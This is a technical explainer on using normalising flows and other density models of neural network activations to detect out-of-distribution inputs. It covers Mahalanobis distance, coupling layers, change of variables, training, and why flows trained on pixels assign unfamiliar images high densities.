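# Normalising flows as density models of neural network activations, and their use in out-of-distribution detection

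## What are activations, and what does it mean for one to be out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a deployed neural network receives an input that differs from its training data. A standard classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, so a network that sorts animals will label a photograph of a car as an animal, often with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits. On average, the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

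Some detection methods examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, rather than the answer itself. They fit a statistical model to the activations that familiar inputs produce and flag any input whose activation is improbable under that model. A normalising flow, an invertible network that assigns an exact density to any point, is one such model. Simpler models came first, so a flow has to detect unfamiliar inputs better than they do to justify its added complexity.

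### What a layer computes

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for a given input is the activation at that layer. It is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The network that produces the activations is called the backbone, and the detectors described below do not change its weights.

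For image classifiers, the usual choice is the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) uses three common backbones, whose penultimate activations contain 512 numbers (ResNet-18), 768 (Swin-T) and 2,048 (ResNet-50). A language model produces a separate activation for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) examines Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model whose 32 layers each produce 4,096 numbers per token. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 100 activations at every layer.

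Activations can reveal an unfamiliar input when the network's answer does not, partly because the answer discards so much information. A ten-class ResNet-18 reduces 512 numbers to ten scores in its last step, so two inputs can have very different activations and nearly the same scores. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) also provides direct evidence from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The average value was nearly the same in every entry of the activation for ImageNet pictures, but it varied widely between entries, with spikes in some, for pictures from iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs that shared no categories with ImageNet.

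Suresh and colleagues found a similar effect in text. They trained a small language model on stories without typos, then analysed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. When every word had a typo, the activations needed nearly 30% more directions than they did for clean text.

It is less clear which layer shows the difference best. The *ReAct* experiments favour the penultimate layer, which the paper explains by noting that early layers respond to edges and textures that familiar and unfamiliar images share. But Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, often got better detection from earlier layers on some test sets. The best layer probably depends on whether the unfamiliar images differ in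 subject or in low-level appearance.

### Probability density

A density is probability per unit of volume. If a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, its density there is 2, because the total area under a density must be 1 and the interval is half a unit wide. The 2 is not itself a probability, but multiplying it by a width gives one, so the chance of landing between 0.1 and 0.2 is 2 × 0.1, or 20%. The chance of hitting any single point is zero, however high the density.

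Densities depend on the units. A quantity spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 has a density of 2, but multiplying it by 10 spreads it from 0 to 5 and lowers the density to 0.2. The effect is much larger in high dimensions, where multiplying every entry of a 512-number activation by 10 divides the density by 10 to the power 512. Researchers therefore work with the natural logarithm of the density, from which the same change subtracts about 1,179. A log density of +900 is high or low only in comparison with the log density of another point on the same scale.

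### Near and far

Data are "out of distribution" (OOD) if they are drawn from a different distribution than the reference data, and "in distribution" if they are drawn from the same one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier papers had not formally defined the term, and proposed a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors. They call a distribution OOD if regions that hold almost all of its probability have arbitrarily little probability under the reference distribution. The definition applies to pairs of input and label, so a car is OOD for a data set of animals, in which a car paired with its label never occurs.

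The standard example is a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For this classifier, CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, is near-OOD, and SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, is far-OOD. Both CIFAR sets come from the same larger collection, so their pictures differ in subject but hardly in style, while house numbers differ in both. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), grouped the datasets this way, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still does.

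The labels "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" have a different meaning on ImageNet. With 1,000 categories, it is hard to say which new subjects are "near", so Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. This makes far-OOD inputs easier to detect by definition, so ImageNet results cannot count as evidence that far-OOD inputs are easier to detect. It is even harder to say what is out of distribution for a language model, because the training set is so large that few people could say with confidence what lies outside it. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained their small model on text they knew to be clean.

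### One odd input, or all of them

An anomaly is a single input that does not belong, whereas a shift is a change in the whole distribution of activations between the data the detector was trained on and the data it now scores. A shift can move the activations of ordinary inputs. For example, if someone replaces a camera with a blurrier one, every picture's activation may move, but the classifier should still recognise a dog in a blurred picture.

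*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares a batch of inputs from training with a batch from use, and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. One of its simulated shifts removed some of the images of a single class. Inspecting inputs one at a time could not have revealed this shift, because every remaining image was ordinary. However, the batch tests cannot determine whether a particular input is an anomaly. The paper also points out that real distributions shift constantly, often harmlessly.

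A detector that scores one input at a time cannot distinguish the two cases. Zhang and colleagues tested this by including blurred, restyled and re-collected ImageNet pictures as normal inputs in their benchmark, and every current method had serious difficulty.

### From a score to an alarm

Nearly all of these detectors follow the same recipe:

1. Run reference inputs through the backbone and record the activation at a chosen layer.
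2. Fit a model to those activations.
3. For each new input, compute an anomaly score from the model, such as the negative log density of its activation.
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The method needs no examples of anomalies. A common rule sets the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, ideally measured on inputs not used to fit the model, since a model tends to score its training data as more typical than new normal data. The rule fixes the false alarm rate at 5% of normal inputs, so when anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalies, a detector that catches all of them also raises 4,995 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 51 is real.

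Researchers mostly compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a random member of one group (here, the anomalies) scores higher than a random member of the other (the normal inputs). For example, if three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 3, and two anomalies score 2.5 and 4, there are six pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. The anomaly at 4 scores higher than all three normal inputs, and the one at 2.5 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 83%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

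A shift, such as a change of camera, might add 5 to every score in this example. The AUROC between the normal inputs and the anomalies would still be 83%, but with the threshold at 3 the detector would flag all five inputs. The AUROC between the original normal scores (1, 2, 3) and the shifted ones (6, 7, 8) would be 100%, because every harmless picture from the new camera would score higher than every original one, just as a perfectly detected anomaly would.

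Many papers also report FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. It is usually the share of anomalies wrongly accepted as normal when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. Zhang and colleagues count anomalies as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive.

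### Rival scores

The oldest baseline is the maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Softmax turns a classifier's raw class scores, its logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. The detector flags inputs whose largest probability is low.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. The energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) retains that level. It is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, and a higher energy indicates a more anomalous input. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number had top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

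ReAct caps large values in the penultimate activation, typically at the 90th percentile of reference values, before the classifier computes its logits. It then applies another score, usually the energy.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses activations instead of logits. It scales each activation to length 1 and measures its distance to the *k*-th closest reference activation, with *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10.

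Zhang and colleagues ran all of these, along with the Mahalanobis distance explained below, on the same backbones. The AUROC values, in percent, are averages over the test sets in each group:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
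| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |

No score is best on every data set. Nearest neighbours rank first on CIFAR-10 but fourth of five on near-OOD ImageNet, and the 2016 baseline is hard to beat on any near-OOD data. A win on one data set is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better in general.

### The Mahalanobis distance

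The Mahalanobis distance does badly in that table, but it matters most for what follows because it is the simplest density model of activations. Write *h* for an activation, *μ* for the mean of the reference activations and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The distance is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

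The inverse covariance scales distance in each direction by the spread in that direction. For example, suppose two uncorrelated entries have mean 0 and standard deviations 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. If the reference activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the log density is a constant minus *D*²/2, so ranking inputs from lowest to highest *D* also ranks them from highest to lowest density.

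Lee and colleagues applied this score to deep classifiers. They computed a mean for each class and one covariance shared by all classes, then used the distance to the nearest class mean as the score. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the anomalies, this gave an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the softmax baseline. Combining several layers and slightly perturbing each input raised the AUROC to 99.1%.

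That success did not carry over to every backbone. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two strong ImageNet classifiers on the same near-OOD test set, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal inputs. The detector missed 31.3% of the anomalies with one classifier and 58.2% with the other, which was the more accurate classifier. The second network's activations varied in length far more than a Gaussian with a shared covariance allows, and anomalies with short activations looked normal. Scaling every activation to length 1 before fitting the Gaussian improved detection consistently across 44 models. The poor ImageNet figures in the table are therefore due partly to the backbone and largely to a wrong assumption about the shape of the activation distribution.

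Detection can also fail, whatever the shape of the distribution, because two kinds of input produce the same activations and no model of those activations can separate them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The training hadn't required the network to tell dogs from cats, and their activations overlapped heavily. On ImageNet backbones, they also trained a linear classifier on labelled activations of both normal and OOD images. Real detectors don't have labelled OOD images, but even with them the classifier couldn't cleanly separate the harder sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find a boundary that a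 linear one misses, though the overlap between cats and dogs is harder to dispute.

A better density model can help only with the other problem, the Gaussian assumption. Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, saw no reason to expect activations in the middle of a network to be exactly Gaussian, so they replaced the Gaussian with a normalising flow, which includes the Gaussian as a special case.

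## How does a normalising flow turn activations into a simple prior?

Calculating a Mahalanobis distance already involves a very simple normalising flow, which statisticians call whitening. Whitening subtracts the mean of the reference activations from an activation, rotates the result so that its entries become uncorrelated, and divides each entry by its standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is the Mahalanobis distance. If the reference activations are Gaussian, whitening them gives a standard Gaussian, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) traces normalising flows back to whitening.

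A modern flow replaces the rotation and rescaling with a neural network, which can bend space as well as stretch it, so it can turn distributions that are far from Gaussian into a Gaussian. The network must have an inverse, and both it and its inverse must be differentiable. The simple target distribution is called the prior, and the point to which the flow maps an activation is called the latent.

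### The change-of-variables formula

Suppose first that an activation is a single number *h*, and that an increasing function *f* maps it to the latent *z* = *f*(*h*). A short interval of width Δ around *h* maps to an interval around *z* whose width is about *f*′(*h*)Δ. Exactly the same inputs fall into both intervals, so both hold the same probability. Probability is density times width, which gives *p*(*h*)Δ = *p*<sub>Z</sub>(*z*) *f*′(*h*)Δ, where *p*<sub>Z</sub> is the density of the prior. The widths cancel:

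$$p(h) = p_Z(f(h))\,|f'(h)|.$$

The absolute value keeps the density positive when *f* is decreasing. As a check, suppose the quantity is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, so its density is 2. If *f* doubles it, the latent is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and has density 1. The derivative of *f* is 2, and multiplying it by the latent's density gives 2, the original density.

Without the derivative, the density in this example would equal 1 across an interval half a unit wide, so the total probability would be one half. Omitting the derivative can also make the total too large. If *f* divides every activation by 1,000, nearly all latents land close to 0, where a standard Gaussian is highest. Every activation then appears very probable, but the area under the curve is 1,000. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) point out in *NICE* that a flow could inflate the likelihood of its data by contracting them in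 this way, and that the derivative exactly counteracts the effect.

An activation with *d* entries has a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian *J*, which records how each entry of the latent responds to each entry of the activation. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the flow multiplies the volume of a tiny box around *h*. In logarithms, the formula becomes

$$\log p(h) = \log p_Z(f(h)) + \log|\det J(h)|.$$

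The left-hand side is the log full density, and the right-hand side is the sum of the log prior density of the latent and the volume term. For a standard Gaussian prior, the log prior density is −(*d*/2) log 2π − ‖*z*‖²/2, so it depends only on the latent's distance from the origin. The volume term is positive where the flow expands space. A well-trained flow expands space where activations are crowded together and have to spread out to match the prior.

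Whitening scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so its volume term is constant, and the prior density and full density rank activations in the same order. Uniformly scaling flows also keep the volume term constant, by design. In other nonlinear flows, the term can vary between activations, so a detector that uses only the prior density may rank them differently from one that uses the full density.

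### Coupling layers

Computing the determinant of an arbitrary matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its size. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, and the cube of 4,096 is about 69 billion. Papamakarios and colleagues advise that the time should grow no faster than the number of entries, which rules out most networks. Designers of flows therefore look for maps whose Jacobian determinant is quick to compute.

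The most common solution is the affine coupling layer, which Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Split the activation into two halves, *h*<sub>a</sub> and *h*<sub>b</sub>.
2. Feed *h*<sub>a</sub> to an ordinary neural network that outputs a log-scale *s* and a shift *t* for every entry of *h*<sub>b</sub>.
3. Copy the first half unchanged, so that *z*<sub>a</sub> = *h*<sub>a</sub>.
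4. Multiply each entry of the second half by the exponential of its log-scale and add its shift, so that *z*<sub>b</sub> = *h*<sub>b</sub> exp(*s*) + *t*.

The layer is easy to invert because it leaves *h*<sub>a</sub> unchanged. Passing *h*<sub>a</sub> through the same network gives the same *s* and *t*, so *h*<sub>b</sub> = (*z*<sub>b</sub> − *t*) exp(−*s*). This doesn't require inverting the network that produces *s* and *t*, so that network can be arbitrarily complex.

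The Jacobian has a block of zeros because *z*<sub>a</sub> does not depend on *h*<sub>b</sub>:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ \partial z_b/\partial h_a & \mathrm{diag}(e^{s}) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \log|\det J| = \sum_i s_i.$$

The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, which here are ones and the scales exp(*s*<sub>i</sub>), so the complicated block in the lower left does not affect it. The volume term is therefore the sum of the log-scales *s*<sub>i</sub>, which the layer has already computed.

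### A worked example

For example, suppose a flow has a single coupling layer that acts on a two-entry activation (*h*₁, *h*₂) with log-scale 0.5*h*₁ and shift −3*h*₁. For the activation (1, 2), the log-scale is 0.5 and the shift is −3. The layer keeps the first entry at 1 and maps the second to 2 × exp(0.5) − 3 ≈ 0.297, so the latent is (1, 0.297).

Under a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, the latent (1, 0.297) has log prior density −1.838 − (1² + 0.297²)/2 = −2.38. Adding the volume term, which is the log-scale of 0.5, gives a log density of −1.88 for the activation (1, 2). The layer can be inverted because it leaves the first entry unchanged, so that entry gives the same log-scale and shift. The second entry is then (0.297 + 3) × 0.607 = 2, which recovers (1, 2).

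The activation (−1, −4.456) shows why the volume term matters. Its log-scale is −0.5 and its shift is +3, which give the latent (−1, 0.297). This latent is exactly as far from the origin as the other one.

| Activation | Latent | Log prior density | Volume term | Log full density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 0.297) | −2.38 | +0.5 | −1.88 |
| (−1, −4.456) | (−1, 0.297) | −2.38 | −0.5 | −2.88 |

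The prior densities are equal, but the full density of (1, 2) is about 2.7 times higher. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes such layers as predicting one part of their input from the other. When *h*₁ is 1, this layer predicts 1.82 for *h*₂, with a standard deviation of 0.61. When *h*₁ is −1, it predicts −4.95, with a standard deviation of 1.65. Both activations differ from their predictions by 0.297 standard deviations, which is the second entry of the latent. The same probability is spread over a narrower range around 1.82, so the density there is higher. The prior density reflects only the difference in standard deviations, while the volume term accounts for the width of the range.

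### From one layer to a useful flow

A single affine layer with a Gaussian prior can only represent a Gaussian distribution for *h*₂ at each value of *h*₁. A useful flow therefore stacks many layers and alternates which half they change. Its total volume term is the sum of the layers' terms, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. Papamakarios and colleagues show that an invertible map to a Gaussian exists for any reasonably smooth distribution with positive density everywhere, but training does not necessarily find it.

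The layers in *NICE* are simpler than affine layers because they add a shift without scaling. Their log-scales are all zero, so a stack of them preserves volume exactly. A final layer multiplies each entry by a fixed, learned factor so that the flow can at least match the overall spread of the data. Dinh and colleagues calculated that it takes at least three layers for every entry to influence every other, and they generally used four. Additive layers are stable and need little compute, but they cannot expand one region while contracting another.

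The affine layers of Real NVP ("real-valued non-volume preserving") can do both, but the benefit may be small. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) trained otherwise similar additive and affine flows on the pixels of CIFAR-10. On test images, the additive flow reached 3.55 bits per dimension and the affine one 3.51. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of entries, so lower is better.

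*Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) improved the step between coupling layers. In this step, Real NVP reverses the order of the entries so that the next layer changes different ones. A fixed random shuffle is an alternative, and neither changes volume. Glow instead multiplies the entries by a learned invertible matrix, which can mix them as well as reorder them. The matrix's determinant must also be computed, but Kingma and Dhariwal build the matrix from triangular factors, so its log-determinant is again a sum along a diagonal. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, the learned matrix fitted the data better than reversal or a fixed shuffle, with both additive and affine coupling layers, and training took about 7% longer.

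Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, do without the split into halves. Each of their layers computes *f*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*), where *g* is a neural network constrained so that it always brings two points closer together. This guarantees an inverse. To find the *x* that produced a given output *y*, start from a guess and repeatedly replace it with *y* − *g*(*x*), which converges to the answer. Every entry can influence every other within one layer, so the Jacobian is no longer triangular, and the volume term becomes an infinite series. In one dimension, it is

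$$\log(1+g') = g' - \frac{(g')^2}{2} + \frac{(g')^3}{3} - \dots$$

If *g*′ is 0.5, the correct value is 0.405, and the first two terms add up to 0.375. Earlier work stopped after a fixed number of terms, and the resulting error grew with the number of dimensions and the flexibility of *g*. Chen and colleagues always compute the first two terms, then a random number of further terms, dividing each further term by the probability of reaching it. The resulting estimates are correct on average, and each uses an average of four terms.

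These layers fitted CIFAR-10 slightly better than the alternatives, with 3.28 bits per dimension against 3.35 for Glow and 3.49 for Real NVP. However, time and memory use vary from one calculation to the next, and so does the estimated density, which means a detector can give the same activation two different scores. Chen and colleagues made the variation negligible in their test results by computing 20 terms before the random ones, but *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) describes situations in which the variance of the estimate should grow without limit.

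The name "residual flow" is confusing because Zisselman and Tamar also use it for their detector, which consists of a whitening step followed by ten coupling layers. The coupling layers model how the activations deviate from a Gaussian distribution. All these designs use a finite stack of layers, whereas continuous flows use a differential equation.

### Maximum-likelihood training

Training adjusts the flow's weights to maximise the average log of the full density over the training activations. With a Gaussian prior, this means minimising the average of ‖*z*‖²/2 minus the volume term. The ‖*z*‖²/2 term pulls latents towards the origin, and the volume term counteracts this contraction.

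A flow with one parameter shows how the prior and volume terms of the loss balance. Suppose the activation has mean 0 and variance *v*, and the flow multiplies it by a positive number *a*. The average loss is *a*²*v*/2 − log *a*, plus a constant. Its derivative, *av* − 1/*a*, is zero when *a* = 1/√*v*, so the best flow divides by the standard deviation. Without the volume term, −log *a*, training would shrink *a* toward zero and collapse every activation toward the same latent. Training therefore needs the volume term even if the finished detector doesn't use it.

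The same principle holds for any flow. Write *p*\* for the true density of the training activations and *q* for the density of their latents. The change-of-variables formula connects these two densities as well, so *p*\*(*h*) = *q*(*z*) |det *J*(*h*)|. The model's density is *p*(*h*) = *p*<sub>Z</sub>(*z*) |det *J*(*h*)|. Divide one by the other, and the determinant cancels:

$$\log\frac{p^*(h)}{p(h)} = \log\frac{q(z)}{p_Z(z)}.$$

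When both sides are averaged over the training distribution, the left side becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density to the model's density, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree. The right side becomes the divergence from the latents' distribution to the prior. Since the flow's weights do not affect *p*\*, maximising the average log density minimises both divergences. A perfectly trained flow would turn the training distribution into exactly the chosen prior.

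This result applies only to the training distribution, because the averages are taken only over training activations. Latents of activations from another distribution need not follow the prior, and the training objective does not push them towards it or away from it. With simple whitening, for example, moving every activation by three standard deviations along one axis moves every latent by three units. In a coupling flow, the networks that compute log-scales and shifts may also receive inputs unlike any they were fitted to, and their outputs then depend on how they extrapolate.

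Kirichenko and colleagues also argue that the architecture and training procedure, not the training loss, determine which unfamiliar inputs receive a high density. Any flow short of the perfect optimum places some probability away from the training data, and one could move that probability to a different region without changing the loss. A flow can therefore fit held-out normal data well and still detect out-of-distribution inputs poorly.

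In practice, invertibility can fail on inputs unlike the training data. Behrmann and colleagues took a Glow model trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10, ran 10,000 images from each of several other sources through it, and tried to recover them from their latents. Rounding errors grew so much that the reconstruction error was infinite for every image of random noise, 39% of small ImageNet pictures, 37% of textures and 25% of scenes, but for no CIFAR-10 or house-number images. The flow of Chen and colleagues had no infinite errors on any set. The inverse of an additive layer can magnify an error only up to a fixed limit, provided the network that computes the shift has such a limit, while affine layers have no limit that holds for all inputs.

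Behrmann and colleagues conclude that densities are not meaningful where the inverse fails. This is a practical danger because a detector runs the flow only forwards, so it returns a score whether or not the inverse works. Running a sample of flagged and accepted activations back through the inverse would reveal the problem with little compute, at least for coupling flows.

### Fitting a flow to activations

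The recorded activations need some preparation before training. Convolutional networks produce a grid of values for each channel, and Zisselman and Tamar average each grid to get one number per channel. They then subtract the mean activation of each input's class, as the Mahalanobis detector does, and whiten the result. A simpler option is to standardise each entry separately, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Abson, Canelli and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, did this with the 57 physical measurements that describe each particle collision in their data. The procedure is the same for activations.

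Standardising is an invertible map, so it contributes to the volume term. This contribution is the same for every activation, so it cannot change their ranking.

Keeping the backbone's weights fixed saves computation and prevents a trivial solution. The volume term accounts for contraction inside the flow but not inside the backbone. If training could also change the backbone, it could raise the density of all normal inputs by squeezing their activations together, which would remove the differences that the detector needs.

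Flows are easiest to train if they start out simple. Zisselman and Tamar set the last layer of each log-scale and shift network to zero, so every coupling layer initially leaves its input unchanged. The detector therefore starts as the Gaussian model and improves with training. Many implementations also limit the log-scales. Abson and colleagues kept them between −0.5 and 0.5, so one layer can stretch an entry by a factor of at most 1.65. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of 1.9 for one flow-based defect detector, which allows a factor of 6.7 per layer. These limits apply to each layer separately, so a deep stack can still stretch space by a very large factor.

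Validation uses normal activations that the flow has not trained on, because a falling training loss doesn't show that the flow fits new data. In the extreme case, maximum likelihood would put all of the probability on the training points and none on new normal ones. Zisselman and Tamar stopped training according to the log-likelihood of 10,000 held-out examples. Abson and colleagues, who had 2.8 million collisions for training and 700,000 for validation, stopped when the validation loss had not improved for five passes through the data. The held-out latents should also have mean 0 and variance 1 in every entry, since otherwise the flow has not turned even normal activations into the prior.

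### Activations that lie near a surface

A density over *d* dimensions requires data that spread out in all *d* of them, and activations often don't. Some entries may be zero for every normal input, and others may be nearly a weighted sum of the rest. If there are fewer reference activations than entries, the estimated covariance matrix always has directions of zero variance, so it has no inverse and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

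A flow's Jacobian determinant can become very large when activations barely vary in some direction. Suppose that *h*₂ equals *h*₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of ε. The best flow subtracts *h*₁ from *h*₂ and divides the difference by ε, which adds −log ε to the volume term. This is 6.9 if ε is 0.001 and 13.8 if ε is one millionth. As ε approaches zero, the log density rises without limit, so training pushes the flow to keep stretching a direction that contains hardly any variation. Dinh and colleagues noted the same limit in *NICE*, where the data effectively lose a dimension when one of the final scaling factors goes to infinity.

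The resulting detector is extremely sensitive. With ε at 0.001, an activation that lies 0.01 off the line lands ten standard deviations from the centre of the prior, and its log density falls by 50. This could indicate an unfamiliar input, since normal inputs never leave the line, or it could be an artefact of running the backbone at a lower numerical precision than before.

Zisselman and Tamar remove the directions in which the reference activations have zero variance, whiten the remaining *k* directions, and train the flow in those *k* dimensions. This was enough in all their experiments, but the detector misses any anomaly that differs from normal inputs only in the discarded directions. They also acknowledge that the method removes only linear dependencies. Points on a circle, for example, vary in both dimensions and have a full-rank covariance, but because they cover no area, they have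 no density in the plane.

Another option is to add noise to the activations, which would give a thin surface some thickness and keep the volume term finite. Kirichenko and colleagues add random noise to each pixel during training to avoid a similar problem, which arises because pixel values are whole numbers. However, noise in the activations would make the detector less sensitive to any deviation smaller than the noise.

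Determinants can also explode because of the flow more than the data. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that training repeatedly failed on high-dimensional data when they combined affine coupling with learned triangular matrices. Limiting the log-scales did not fully solve the problem, and larger networks made it worse. They saw no such failures with additive coupling, or when they combined affine coupling with matrices whose determinant was fixed at one. So an exploding volume term does not prove that the activations lie near a surface. The eigenvalues of the activations' covariance are a more direct test, but they miss curved surfaces such as the circle.

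## Why fit the flow to activations instead of pixels?

Flows trained directly on images often give some unfamiliar images a higher density than their own training images, so a detector that flags low-density images can miss them. Training on images does have advantages. The flow takes each pixel value as an entry of the vector and needs no backbone, so the method is simpler than recording activations and does not depend on what another network has learned.

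### Higher densities for unfamiliar pictures

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned higher densities to the house numbers in SVHN than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 pictures 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Each picture has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture, and a typical house number had about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

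The same thing happened with FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. A flow trained on it assigned 2.96 bits per dimension to new clothing images and only 1.83 to the handwritten digits of MNIST. Flows trained on ImageNet or on the celebrity portraits of CelebA also gave house numbers higher densities. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained flows did not correct it.

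The effect runs in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 pictures a lower density, as one would hope. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to variance. In their account, the pixels of the two sets have similar means, but those of the house numbers vary less, so house numbers lie near the centre of the CIFAR-10 distribution, where the density is high. As a check, they moved the pixels of both sets towards mid-grey, and the densities rose. A picture of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

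Some of this ranking exists before the flow is trained. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) found in *InFlow* that a Real NVP with its weights set to zero already gave CelebA portraits lower densities than other pictures. Coupling layers with zero weights copy their input, so the density depends only on how far the pixel values lie from the origin.

Leaving out the volume term does not always correct the ranking. In the CIFAR-10 flow, house numbers had a slightly lower prior density than CIFAR-10 pictures, as they should, but their larger volume term outweighed the difference. Nalisnick and colleagues then trained a Glow with additive coupling layers, whose volume term is the same for every picture, so only the prior density could affect the ranking. House numbers still received a higher density than CIFAR-10 pictures.

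### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues examined individual coupling layers to find out how a flow produces such a ranking. Training favours large scales because they raise the volume term. But a large scale also pushes the latent away from the origin and lowers its prior density, unless the shift cancels most of the pixel's value. To cancel it, the layer has to use the half of the pixels it copies to predict the half it changes.

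For example, if the predictions are typically off by 0.1, the layer can multiply the errors by 10 and still produce latent entries of about 1. This adds log 10, or 2.3, to the volume term for every changed value. One layer changes 1,536 of the values in a CIFAR-10 picture, so it can add about 3,500. A picture therefore gets a high density if its pixels are easy to predict, whatever it depicts.

In almost any picture, a pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, which tend to have similar colours. Real NVP usually splits pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each pixel it changes is surrounded by pixels it copies. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the predictions of a flow trained on clothing and found that they closely matched handwritten digits, which were not in its training data. The flow's scale factors, which raise the likelihood as they grow, were largest in the background and in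 other patches of one colour. This explains why plain pictures such as digits and house numbers get such high likelihoods.

Besides using neighbouring pixels, a flow can predict pixels well by passing information between its layers. In another experiment, the layers alternated between changing the bottom half of the picture using the top half and changing the top half using the bottom half. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the second predicted the top half almost perfectly. It did so even for digits, although a network trained only on clothing could not have worked out the top of a digit from its bottom. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half for the second layer to decode, and this also works on unfamiliar pictures.

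If these shortcuts cause the problem, blocking them should help. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- They compared three ways of splitting the pixels, in flows of the same size. With the checkerboard, digits had higher densities than clothing, and house numbers had higher densities than portraits. Splitting the picture into top and bottom halves improved the ranking, but the unfamiliar pictures still had higher densities on average. A third pattern used each quarter of the picture to change the next, so that information had to pass through several layers before it returned to the quarter it came from. Clothing now scored higher than digits on average, but portraits still scored slightly lower than house numbers.
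- They added a bottleneck to the networks that compute the scales and shifts, forcing all information through as few as 10 numbers for clothing or 30 for portraits. The narrower the bottleneck, the lower the density of digits became, while that of clothing stayed the same. House numbers still scored slightly higher than portraits.

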